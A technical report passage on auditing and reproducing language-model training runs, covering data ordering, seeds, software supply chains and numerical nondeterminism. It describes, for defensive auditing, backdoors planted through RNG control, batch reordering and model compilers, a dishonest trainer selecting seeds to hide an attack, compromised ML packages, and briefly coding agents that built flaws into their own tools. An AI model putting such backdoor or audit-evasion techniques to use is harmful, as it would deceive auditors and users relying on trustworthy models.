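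1. **Choose a source.** A random number generator that starts from the seed 42 picks which of the four datasets supplies the next document. The probability is proportional to the dataset's intended share of tokens divided by its average document length. The mathematics and science collection supplies 8% of the tokens, but its documents are long, so the generator picks it only about 1.6% of the time.
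2. **Order the shards.** A second generator shuffles each dataset's shards. Its seed combines 42, the number of the current pass through the data, and a SHA-256 hash of the dataset's name. Python has its own built-in hash for text, but by default its values change each time a program starts.
3. **Order the documents.** A third generator shuffles the documents within each shard, using the same ingredients plus the shard's identity.
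4. **Cut the text into windows.** The program joins the documents end to end with a separator token after each one, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 and has to predict the token that follows each of them, which is why the window needs one extra.
5. **Hand out the windows.** Each training step takes the next block of consecutive windows. With R GPUs numbered from 0, GPU r processes window m if

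m mod R = r

that is, if dividing m by R leaves the remainder r. Suppose a step uses windows 0 to 11. With four GPUs, GPU 0 processes windows 0, 4 and 8. With two GPUs, it processes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Both clusters process the same twelve windows in that step, and a single GPU could do so as well. For most of the OPEN-1B run, each step used 1,152 windows, or 24 for each of the 48 GPUs.

So that training can resume after an interruption, the program saves the number of documents taken from each dataset, the number of passes made through each, the state of the first generator and any tokens left over from the last window. None of this depends on the number of GPUs, so the engineers could continue on a smaller cluster after a hardware failure without changing the order of the data. Adding up the GPUs' results in a fixed order is a separate problem.

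### Random numbers as a way in

A pseudorandom number generator turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which makes an exact replay possible. An attacker who controls the seed therefore also controls every value the program draws from the generator.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) collects attacks that work this way. An attacker can reorder batches to slow training, lower accuracy or plant a backdoor. An attacker who controls the random cropping and recolouring of training images can also plant a backdoor, with little effect on overall accuracy. Another attack makes the model unfair to chosen classes by targeting dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

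Prabhu and colleagues also found that popular software sets seeds in different ways. PyTorch normally gets an unpredictable value from the operating system, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock. JAX requires the user to supply a seed. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default.

A guessable random seed can compromise privacy. TensorFlow Federated trains models on many people's devices and can add random noise to hide each person's contribution, but it derives the seed for some of that noise from the server's clock. An attacker who can guess the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million possible seeds to try, and can subtract the noise after finding the right one.

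RNGGuard, a defence by Prabhu and colleagues, first scans a library's source code for functions that use random numbers. It then works in one of two modes. The static mode replaces unsafe calls while the program runs, for example by supplying a generator with an unpredictable seed. The dynamic mode tests whether the numbers follow the expected distribution. In one test, the researchers altered the function that sets a network's initial weights so that it drew from the wrong distribution, and RNGGuard detected the change.

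The static mode slows training much less than the dynamic mode. One pass through a small image dataset took 15 seconds without protection, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. In training with privacy noise, the static mode added 16.5% to the running time and the dynamic mode added 650%. Running the tests in the background on a tenth of the sequences reduced the dynamic mode's time from 571 seconds to 108, compared with 55 seconds without protection.

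RNGGuard is better suited to a trainer who fears outside attackers than to an auditor who distrusts the trainer. If it supplies a fresh seed and nobody records it, nobody can replay the run. The dynamic mode warns when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so about one in a hundred tests of an untampered generator will raise a false alarm. A statistical test also can't detect a seed that someone selected on purpose. A dishonest trainer could try thousands of ordinary seeds and keep the one whose batch order best helps an attack, and the numbers it produces would still look random.

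A conventional seed such as 42 makes this kind of search harder. But OPEN-1B's data order also depends on the names and contents of its datasets, so a trainer using the same method could keep 42 and try small changes to the names or contents instead. It would be safer to publish commitments to the data and code first, then take the seed from an unpredictable public event, such as a lottery draw. The seed can be public if it only determines the order of the data. A seed used to generate privacy noise must stay secret, because anyone who knows it can remove the noise.

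### Version-control tools and official guidance

Git records versions of code and identifies every file by a hash. It handles very large files badly, so tools such as Git LFS and DVC store the data elsewhere and keep a small text file with its hash in the code repository. One commit can then specify the exact version of both the code and the data. PyTorch's older data-loading tools included a step that stops the program if a file's hash doesn't match the expected one.

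A trainer should hash the data files with SHA-256 rather than MD5, which DVC and the example in PyTorch's documentation both use. MD5 is good enough for detecting accidental damage, but researchers long ago learned how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest trainer could prepare a clean file and a poisoned one with matching hashes, train on the poisoned file and show the auditor the clean one.

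Official advice now covers much of this. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to hash data in storage and in transit, and to sign each dataset when they first take it in. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and a signed, append-only ledger should record every change. A permanently cropped or resized image should get a separate entry. The guidance follows the six stages of an AI system's life set out by the US standards institute NIST, and refers readers to NIST publications for access controls and secure deletion.

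Later NSA guidance on the whole AI supply chain, issued in March 2026, also mentions training data, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still cited the purchase of expired domains as a reason to verify downloaded data.

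An organisation that followed the 2025 advice could give an auditor a dated, signed dataset. To repeat the training, the auditor would also need the order of the data and the random seeds.

### Which models release enough data, and what deletions do

The developers of most well-known open models, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, publish the weights but not the full training data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the training. Donaghy and colleagues name four model families whose developers also release the data and the recipe: OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia. Pythia's developers trained its models on the same data in the same order and published tools for rebuilding that order. An auditor can therefore check what data these models were trained on, but retraining them on other hardware will not produce exactly the same weights because of differences in rounding.

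Removing data interferes with a later audit only if it happens after training. Apertus's developers excluded websites that had opted out of data collection and filtered out personal information before training, and both steps are part of the recipe. The data used to train Pythia was changed afterward. Its developers used the Pile, a text collection that included pirated books. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had copies of the Pile taken offline, and other people then circulated versions without the books. Those versions have different hashes and cannot be used to reproduce Pythia.

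Privacy requests can have the same effect on any dataset. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only database but also accepts that organisations may need to delete old material.

A trainer can limit the damage by leaving a placeholder that records the deleted document's hash and its length in tokens. The hash should include a secret random number, as in a cryptographic commitment, so that short private texts are harder to guess. The recorded length lets an auditor still cut all the other windows in the right places. An average OPEN-1B document has about 1,356 tokens and usually falls within a single step, so one deletion typically makes one of the 80,957 steps impossible to replay. The auditor has to trust the trainer's result for that step but can check the rest.

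Scattered deletions, however, can affect most of a run. For most of its run, OPEN-1B read about 3,500 documents per step. If 0.1% of the documents disappeared at random, the average step would lose three or four, and about 97% of the steps would lose at least one. An auditor could then replay only about 3% of the run from public data, unless the trainer kept the deleted documents and could lawfully show them in private.

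## Building the training software reproducibly

An auditor who has the right data in the right order still needs the software the trainer used. Most of it comes precompiled by other people, which exposes it to build-time attacks like the one on SolarWinds.

When a training script multiplies two matrices, it calls a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which supplies the standard parts for building and training models. The framework selects a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the GPU. The driver loads the kernel, and firmware inside the GPU controls how it runs. Nvidia's GPU software is called CUDA, and AMD's is ROCm.

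| Layer | Examples | Can an outsider rebuild it from source? |
|---|---|---|
| Training script | The trainer's own Python code | It needs no compiling, so publishing it is enough. |
| Python packages | PyTorch Lightning | Usually, but often not to an identical file. |
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | Yes, though the build is long and has many inputs. |
| Compiled kernels | Matrix multiplication, attention | On AMD, mostly. On Nvidia, only with the help of Nvidia's closed tools. |
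| Vendor libraries | cuBLAS and cuDNN (Nvidia), rocBLAS and MIOpen (AMD) | AMD's, yes. Nvidia's main ones, no. |
| Driver | The software that connects the operating system to the GPU | AMD's, yes. Nvidia's, only the part inside the operating system's kernel. |
| Firmware | Code on the GPU's control processors | Generally no, for either company. |

### Pinning, containers and rebuilding

A trainer can pin the software for a run in three ways, but only rebuilding the software would reveal that someone had tampered with a machine that built it.

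- **Pinning** means listing the exact version of every package, preferably with its hash. The installer then rejects any other file. As *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) explains, such a hash confirms that a package has not changed since its publication, but not that it matches any particular source code.
- **A container image** bundles the files of a working system, so that the auditor runs the same copies as the trainer. It leaves out the operating system's kernel and the firmware, and Nvidia's container tools normally add the driver libraries from the machine that runs it.
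- **Rebuilding** means compiling every program again from source on an independent machine and comparing the hashes.

Suppose an attacker controls the machine that builds a framework's official releases. The pinned hash then matches the tampered file, and the container includes that file. Everyone who follows the recipe trains with the same malicious code and gets the same weights. But someone who compiles the published source on a clean machine gets a different file.

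Python packages often differ between builds, mostly because the package file records the build time. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* summarises a study in which Benedetti and colleagues built 4,000 packages from each of six collections, varying the clock, language settings and file order between builds. Only 12.2% of the Python packages came out identical, and the recorded build time caused 87.7% of the failures. Small patches to the packaging tools raised the share of identical packages to 98%. The rest ran their own code during the build, which gave varying results.

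Compilers can be reproducible too. The developers of the programming language Go removed ten sources of variation from its compiler and related tools. Since 2023, these tools have been identical regardless of which machine builds them, and an independent developer has reproduced more than 2,672 builds.

### PyTorch, JAX, CUDA and ROCm

PyTorch is harder to build than an ordinary Python package. Ludovic Courtès, a developer of the Guix operating system, found that it is mainly a large C++ program that includes copies of 41 other projects' source code (LWN's *Courtès: What's in a package* (2021)). Anyone who reviews PyTorch's source has to review those copies too.

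Guix and a similar system, Nix, name each build after a hash of its declared inputs, so two builds can have the same name but different contents. *python-pytorch is not reproducible* (Courtès, 2021) reports that this happened when two of Guix's build servers compiled PyTorch 1.9.0 from the same inputs. In its guide to building PyTorch with CUDA in Nix, the packaging company Flox also promises declared inputs. These are a good start, but they do not establish that two builds match.

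Debian has done better with a simpler version of PyTorch. Its main collection accepts only free software, so its PyTorch package runs on ordinary processors and does not use CUDA. In March 2025 the Reproducible Builds project compiled version 2.6.0 of this package twice under different conditions and got identical files. Six months later a newer revision no longer compiled in Debian's development version. The error in Debian's bug report *pytorch* (2025) concerned a call to gloo, a library for communication between machines, and suggests that gloo had changed. An auditor therefore has to keep the old versions of every dependency and compiler, as well as PyTorch's source.

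JAX's source is also public, and its build system can download fixed versions of Nvidia's files instead of using whatever the builder has installed, which removes one cause of mismatches between builds. Most of ROCm is open, and Debian, Nix and Guix all compile parts of it from source. None of this amounts to a published hash match for a full GPU training system, from framework to driver.

### What closed libraries prevent

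An auditor can hash Nvidia's cuBLAS library and confirm that the trainer used the same file as everyone else. But if someone had compromised Nvidia's build machines, everyone would have the same tampered file, and outsiders could not detect the tampering by rebuilding the library. Outsiders also cannot repair old versions that stop working, and they depend on Nvidia to keep old versions available.

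A trainer can replace some closed libraries with open kernels, but code for Nvidia GPUs usually still passes through Nvidia's closed assembler, which produces the final machine code. An auditor could read the kernel's source and still not know whether the assembler had added anything.

### Code that does not exist until the run starts

Even a fully rebuilt set of packages may not contain all the code that trains the model, because frameworks and drivers can compile some of it while the program is running (just-in-time compilation). PyTorch's `torch.compile` generates new kernels this way, and JAX compiles most of its work this way. Nvidia's driver can also translate a kernel for the particular GPU when a program loads it, so a different driver version can produce different machine code.

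Autotuning software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Which version is fastest may depend on the GPU's temperature or on what else the machine is doing. Two machines with identical containers can therefore run different kernels, and those kernels may round their results differently.

Programs usually save the generated code in a cache to start faster next time. If an attacker replaced a kernel in that cache, every package on the machine would still have the right hash. A trainer can reduce the risk by starting with an empty cache, switching off autotuning or recording its choices, and adding the hashes of the generated kernels to the training record. An auditor can then generate the kernels independently and compare their hashes with those in the record.

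### Compilers that reinsert a backdoor

Rebuilding software also requires a compiler, which may itself contain a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker adds code to a compiler's source that recognises the login program and inserts a secret password into it.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions.
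3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting compiler and deletes the additions from the source.

The source is now clean, but compiling it with the installed compiler produces a new compiler that also has the backdoor. The build can still be reproducible, because everyone who starts with the infected compiler gets the same infected file.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Let s be the compiler's source and A the suspect compiler, which its makers say they produced by compiling s with A itself. The auditor also needs a second, unrelated compiler, T:

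```
X₁ = T(s)       compile the source with T
X₂ = X₁(s)      compile the same source with the result
check: X₂ = A
```

X₁ and A contain different machine code, because T translates programs in its own way. But if both are faithful translations of s, they behave the same way and produce the same file when they compile s, so X₂ should equal A bit for bit. If A has Thompson's backdoor and T does not, X₂ will lack the backdoor and differ from A. T can contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this test. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and used it to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

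The test works only if compilation is deterministic and the suspect compiler's source is available. An auditor can therefore use it on the open-source compilers that build PyTorch's C++ code, but not on Nvidia's assembler. The closest alternative for checking the assembler is to repeat a training step with another manufacturer's chip and software.

Bootstrappable builds address the same problem by removing the need for a large ready-made compiler. Developers start from a program small enough for a person to inspect, use it to build a simple compiler, and use that to build better ones. Guix can start from a 357-byte file. This protects the ordinary software underneath a framework, but the chain still depends on the processor and its firmware, and it cannot produce Nvidia's closed-source files.

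### Backdoors added when a model is compiled

Many companies compile a finished model before using it, to make it run faster on a particular device. *ImpNet* (2022) showed that an infected compiler can add a backdoor at this stage. The researchers modified TVM, a popular compiler for neural networks, to insert a trigger detector into the model and make the model's final output depend on that detector. The training data and the original weights remain clean, so repeating the training would not expose the attack. If the compilation is reproducible, the attack can be detected by compiling the same weights with a clean copy of TVM and comparing the two compiled models.

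*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) showed that even an unmodified commercial compiler can turn an apparently harmless model into a backdoored one. Compilers rearrange calculations for speed, which slightly changes the numerical results, and an attacker can prepare a model whose backdoor becomes active only after those changes. Compiling the model again would reproduce the backdoor, so comparing the two compiled versions would not reveal it. Because the attacker has tampered with the weights, an auditor would have to repeat the training to find that the declared recipe does not produce them. Testers should also examine the compiled model, since the model behaves normally before compilation.

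### Compromised machine-learning packages

Attackers compromised two widely used AI packages in 2026, one of them twice. Their immediate aim was to steal passwords and access keys, but code that can steal keys from a training machine could also change what the machine computes.

LiteLLM is a Python package that connects programs to many different language models. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malware. A rebuild from that source would not have contained the malware. Afterwards the developers published hashes of the releases they had audited (LiteLLM's *Security Update*, 2026). Users could check that their file matched an audited release, but they still had to trust the audit.

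In October, an attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to publish v1.107.0 (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). An employee had accidentally published a master key in May, and nobody had revoked it. The attacker used the key to obtain the access token of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, then stole two engineers' tokens. With the owner's token, the attacker switched off the release system's protections and redirected it to a malicious repository. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Releases normally needed approval from a special account on a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week.

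The malicious repository was Berri-AI/litellm, and the real one is BerriAI/litellm (The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). A rebuild from the real repository would have exposed the attack if honest LiteLLM builds match, but one from the address in the release system's settings would have reproduced the malware. An outside researcher reported the attack 26 minutes after the release reached PyPI, and PyPI blocked it after about an hour and three quarters. A slower rebuild would have protected only users who waited for its result before installing.

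The other package, PyTorch Lightning, is a tool for organising training runs. On April 30, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions 13 minutes apart that began stealing credentials as soon as a program loaded the package (Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*). Sonatype blamed a compromised publisher account, while the maintainers' advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still listed the cause as under investigation on May 12. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa found no GitHub release for either version, and found evidence that the attacker had built the package on a different machine from the usual one. A rebuilder would have had no matching release to start from, so a rule that allowed only independently rebuilt packages would have blocked both versions.

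Legitimate Python packages often fail to match a rebuild from source, so comparing the contents of the Lightning packages would have been more useful than checking the hash alone. The malicious versions contained an 11-megabyte JavaScript file, which a comparison would have shown. Google's OSS Rebuild service makes such comparisons for thousands of packages.

### A proposed standard for AI models

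In June 2026 Hatta proposed seven requirements for reproducible builds of AI systems. They are meant for artificial general intelligence, which the proposal defines as AI that can repeatedly improve or replicate itself, but most of them would apply to present models:

1. The trainer lists every input in machine-readable form, including the exact data, the initial weights or seed, and a description of the software and hardware that others can check against hashes.
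2. The training is deterministic. If that is infeasible at large scale, the trainer states how much numerical difference is acceptable and which statistical test decides.
3. The trainer either names the exact hardware or supplies libraries that replace the non-deterministic operations.
4. Independent organisations retrain the model, or at least run it again, and publish hashes of the results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log of every change, to which it can only add.
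6. Any training code that the system modifies must also give reproducible results, and people must be able to audit the modification.
7. The cost stays manageable, for example by starting with small models and checking only parts of a run.

Hatta describes the sixth as a research target that no existing design is known to meet.

The first and third requirements would make trainers disclose much more than they do now, but they let trainers pin software instead of rebuilding it, which does not solve the problem of a compromised build machine. A trainer could list the hash of a tampered copy of PyTorch and still comply. The independent organisations in the fourth requirement would not notice if they installed the same copy. To close this gap, they would have to compile the open software themselves, ideally with more than one compiler, and list the closed files they could not check. The inventory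 should also include any kernels the software generates during the run.

The sixth requirement has to include an audit because a flaw can pass from one version to the next even when every build is reproducible, as with Thompson's compiler and the coding agents that built flaws into their own tools.

Hatta accepts that, at 2026 prices, most organisations cannot be expected to reproduce the full training of a trillion-parameter model. Rebuilding the training software is far cheaper, since one machine can compile PyTorch in hours and auditors of many different models can use the result.

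## Why two runs of the same recipe give different weights

Two training runs can use the same data, code and seeds and still end with different weights, because computers round the result of almost every addition. Many trainers keep a model's numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. In that format, the total of 256, 1 and 1 depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

```
(256 + 1) + 1 = 256
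256 + (1 + 1) = 258
```

The result of 256 + 1 + 1 in bfloat16 depends on the order of addition. A bfloat16 number has eight significant binary digits, which can represent every whole number up to 256 but only the even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the computer adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

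GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, which also loses small additions once the total is large enough. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Even 64-bit arithmetic rounds. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

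Rounding is deterministic, so the same machine adding the same numbers in the same order gets the same bits. Two runs differ only if something changes the order of the additions, the way the machine rounds, or the numbers themselves.

| Cause | Can it differ between two runs on one unchanged machine? | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Yes, at any time | A different GPU |
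| Kernels chosen by timing | Yes | A different GPU or software version |
| Sums across GPUs | Sometimes, if the software picks another route | A different network or number of GPUs |
| Kernels chosen by fixed rules | Not if the batch size stays the same | Batch size, library version, GPU type |
| Fused multiply-add | No | Compiler, driver or GPU type |
| Very small numbers set to zero | No | Compiler settings or GPU type |
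| Arithmetic built into the chip | No | GPU type |
| Random number generators | No | GPU type or software version |
| Number of GPUs | No | A hardware failure or a move to another cluster |

### Causes that vary on one machine

A fast way to combine results from many GPU cores into one total is atomic addition, in which each core adds its part as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that no contribution is lost, but the contributions can arrive in any order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) attributes the order to conditions that change from moment to moment, such as memory delays, clock speed and heat.

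In language-model training, atomic additions matter most in the backward pass of attention, which computes the gradients for the part of the model that relates each token to other tokens. The GPU divides the text among its cores, so many cores each compute part of the gradient for one token. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated an identical backward pass ten times and found that the largest difference in the gradient averaged 0.00049 when attention was limited to earlier tokens, as in most language models. In a mode that fixes the order of additions, the difference was zero. *FoldAttention* (2026) compared several attention kernels and found that those without a fixed order gave bit-identical results on at most 8% of the input shapes tested.

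Autotuning can also make two runs on one machine differ, because the fastest kernel in one timing test may not be the fastest in the next. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, warned about this in Nvidia's libraries, which compared kernels by default. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, explain that the choice of kernel affects the result because a kernel cuts a matrix into tiles, and the tile shape that runs fastest also determines the order of the additions. An autotuner may search hundreds of versions with no way to identify which ones give the same bits.

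A cluster also has to add up the gradients from all its GPUs. It can do this in a ring, where partial totals pass from one GPU to the next, or in a tree, where small groups of GPUs combine their totals and then the groups combine theirs. The communication software often selects the method based on the network and the amount of data, so a job that restarts on other machines may add the gradients in a different order.

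Engineers disagree about whether to use a ring or a tree to add numbers across GPUs reproducibly. The deterministic mode in AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* selects a ring. *Fix batch invariant mode* (wwwjn, April 2026) replaced a ring with a tree in torchtitan, a PyTorch training library, because the ring was "not deterministic". Their different aims may explain the disagreement. AMD wants repeated runs of the same job to match, while torchtitan's developers wanted the training software to match separate software that generates text. A ring divides the data into pieces that start at different GPUs, so the order of addition for a given number can depend on its position in the data. That order stays the same when an identical job is repeated but may change in a different program.

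### Why batch size changes the result

Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines showed that, for most text generation, this does not happen because GPU cores work concurrently and finish in an unpredictable order, which was the usual explanation. Generating text uses only the forward pass, which turns inputs into predictions and normally contains no atomic additions. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical bits every time.

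The variation comes from the number of requests the server handles together. With a large batch, each core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial totals, which changes the order of the additions. Users see random variation because they cannot control how many other people are using the server, but the server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same batches.

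Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the kernels added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Cankaya later found the same effect in two widely used programs for running models. The number of other requests in a batch could change a result, but their content never did. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results. When the software was reading a prompt rather than writing an answer, batch size had no effect on results for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

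The older explanation is still common. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) attributes the changing order to processes running concurrently on the GPU, although its experiments vary the batch size. In these experiments, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This helps explain why the Feynman answers agreed for so long, since a tiny shift changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely.

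The distinction matters to an auditor because a trainer can record the batch size but not the order in which thousands of cores finished. Most training recipes fix the batch size, and Qiang and colleagues note that large training batches rarely need split sums. But an auditor with less memory may have to process each batch in smaller portions, which can change the kernels used. Reinforcement learning runs can also differ because the model trains on answers it has just generated. If the load on the generating server changes those answers, the two runs no longer have the same training data.

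The older explanation remains partly right for training, because attention's backward pass does use atomic additions unless the trainer turns them off.

### Causes that appear when the machine or its configuration changes

Cankaya repeated text-generation runs with the same GPU type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size, and got identical results except for a few models whose kernels used atomic additions. Results matched even between A100 GPUs rented from two cloud companies. Small manufacturing differences between chips of the same type therefore do not seem to matter, but changes to the software or the type of chip often do.

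Moving from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to 12.1 changed a Qwen model's internal values by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100. Nvidia does not publish the rules its matrix library, cuBLAS, uses to choose kernels. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the library's choices and had to list the kernel for each matrix shape.

**Fused multiply-add.** Some instructions multiply two numbers and add a third before rounding once, while others round after each operation. On a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits, this can decide whether anything is left:

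```
separate:  1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, rounded to 1.02;  1.02 − 1.02 = 0
fused:     1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001
```

A compiler usually decides which kind to use. Graphics drivers also compile some kernels, so Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update can change the bits too.

Two runs can give different weights because their machines handle very small numbers differently. Each number format has a range close to zero where numbers lose precision, and some chips and compiler settings replace numbers in that range with zero to save time. In the 16-bit format fp16, the range begins just below 0.000061, so adding 0.00004 and 0.00004 gives about 0.00008 on a machine that keeps such numbers and 0 on one that does not.

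GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits, and software cannot change how those circuits group their additions. On an A100, the bfloat16 circuit adds eight products to the running total at a time, and other GPU generations use different groupings. Nvidia's chips also use built-in tables to approximate exponentials and square roots. Cankaya found that these approximations can be off by up to two units in the last binary place, and that the tables differ between chip designs.

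The same seed can produce different random numbers on different GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that five types of Nvidia GPU agreed when PyTorch generated up to 40,960 random numbers at once. One of the older types began to differ at 40,961, and another at 69,633. PyTorch divides long lists among many parallel threads, and the division depends on the GPU. This is more serious than a rounding difference, because dropout would then switch off different parts of the network.

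**The number of GPUs.** If GPUs fail during a run, the trainer may continue with fewer. OPEN-1B's method keeps the same text in the same order when this happens, but the additions can still change. Suppose four windows of text contribute 256, 1, 1 and 1 to a bfloat16 gradient, and the cluster assigns them to GPUs as OPEN-1B does. With two GPUs, one handles the first and third windows and the other handles the second and fourth:

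```
four GPUs:  ((256 + 1) + 1) + 1 = 256
two GPUs:   (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 258
```

The result can also change when the same number of GPUs divide the work differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested several ways for eight GPUs to share the storage of gradients and other values during fine-tuning. One arrangement gave a higher loss (a measure of the model's error) than the reference runs on 44 of 48 steps. A new layout may therefore shift a run's results in one direction as well as adding noise, although the test had only two reference runs. But when Cankaya placed successive layers of a model on one, two or four GPUs, the results stayed the same, because the GPUs only passed finished values to each other.

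### How one differing bit spreads

Suppose one weight differs between two runs in its last bit. In the next forward pass, the difference slightly changes its layer's output, and every later layer receives changed values. The model's error changes a little, and the backward pass carries the change into gradients throughout the model. After the update, many weights differ, and each affects the next step in the same way. Rounding sometimes removes a difference, but a large model does so many calculations that some differences almost always survive.

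*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured this in three runs of a one-billion-parameter model with the same seed, code and starting weights. Two ran on one machine and the third on another machine with the same type of GPU. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of weights, w and v, as

distance = ‖w − v‖ / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After the first step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed, although the distance was only 0.0000025. By step 100 it was 0.019 on the same machine and 0.020 between machines. If the growth was steady, the distance increased by about 9% per step.

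The training log did not show the first differences because it printed only four digits. Differences first appeared in the logged gradient size between steps 4 and 6, and in the logged loss between steps 7 and 26. An auditor who compared only the logs would have concluded that the runs matched at first. The researchers suspected that atomic additions in attention's backward pass caused the differences, but did not test that kernel separately.

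The first difference between two runs can be extremely small. The same paper cites a 2021 experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of one starting weight in image classifiers caused about as much variation in final performance as any other source of randomness.

### How far apart the final models are

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues trained a 23-million-parameter image classifier and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter language model on three types of Nvidia GPU. They used the same seed and software and turned on the deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types diverged. The final weights differed by an average of 1.1 between GPU types, less than 1% of the difference of 133 between runs that read the data in different orders.

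The 2026 experiment found a much larger effect. Its researchers trained the one-billion-parameter model twice from scratch with the same seed on the same type of GPU, for 69,369 steps each time. The final distance between the two models was 1.32, compared with 1.42 between two models trained with different seeds. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal overall size would be about √2, or 1.41, apart, so using the same seed left the models only slightly more alike than using different ones. These runs did not use deterministic settings, and the model was much larger than Srivastava and colleagues', so the two studies do not contradict each other. But the small gap found in 2024 is not a safe guide to larger models.

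The models had nearly the same loss on text they had not seen in training, but they did not behave identically. After the models were trained further to become assistants, the researchers gave them harmful requests written to get around their safety training and compared which requests each model refused. The correlation in refusals was about 0.98 between assistants made from the same base model, 0.84 to 0.85 between assistants whose base models came from separate runs with the same seed, and 0.81 when the base models had different seeds.

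The same researchers also tried to reproduce a published model with 150 million parameters, which put them in much the same position as an auditor. Their starting weights matched the original exactly, but they had a different type of GPU and could not recover the exact library versions. They had decided in advance that their model's perplexity on eleven collections of text should stay within 1% of the published values, but the largest difference was 4.7%. A second run with the same seed and settings differed from their first by as much as 15.6%. With that much variation between honest runs, the 4.7% difference could not show whether the published model had followed its recipe.

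## Repeating a large run exactly on the same hardware

An auditor who has the trainer's software and type of GPU can reproduce the weights exactly if nothing in the run varied by chance. Chance variation comes mostly from atomic additions, kernels that the software picks by timing them, and sums that take different routes between GPUs. The main training frameworks have deterministic modes that remove many of these causes, but switching the mode on may not be enough to make repeated runs match.

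### What the deterministic modes cover

The command `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use deterministic operations where they exist and stop with an error where they don't. With the option `warn_only=True`, PyTorch prints a warning and continues instead. Attention then still uses its nondeterministic backward pass, so a run can finish in this mode and give different results when repeated. According to Nvidia's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, its TAO training toolkit uses this option by default but also forces a deterministic attention kernel. Even in deterministic mode, PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) advises users not to count on identical results across releases, code revisions or platforms, so the mode helps only an auditor who has the same release and platform as the trainer.

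JAX uses the XLA compiler, developed by the OpenXLA project, which treats autotuning and atomic additions as separate problems. One setting removes both by excluding nondeterministic operations and turning off autotuning's timing tests. With this setting, compilation fails if an operation has no deterministic version, and some operations become much slower because they have to sort their data first. To keep fast kernels, a trainer can run the timing tests once, save the kernel choices and set XLA to stop if any choice is missing. An auditor with the saved file would then get the same kernels.

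Megatron-LM is Nvidia's library for training language models on many GPUs. Its deterministic mode covers autotuned kernels in state-space layers, an alternative to attention. Nvidia says the mode reuses saved tuning results if the installed software supports that, and otherwise picks the configuration with the lowest estimated memory use. In AMD's training software, Megatron's deterministic mode will not start unless the user also turns off `torch.compile`, autotuning and atomic additions in AMD's matrix library. AMD says the number of GPUs, the division of work among them and the library versions generally have to stay the same too.

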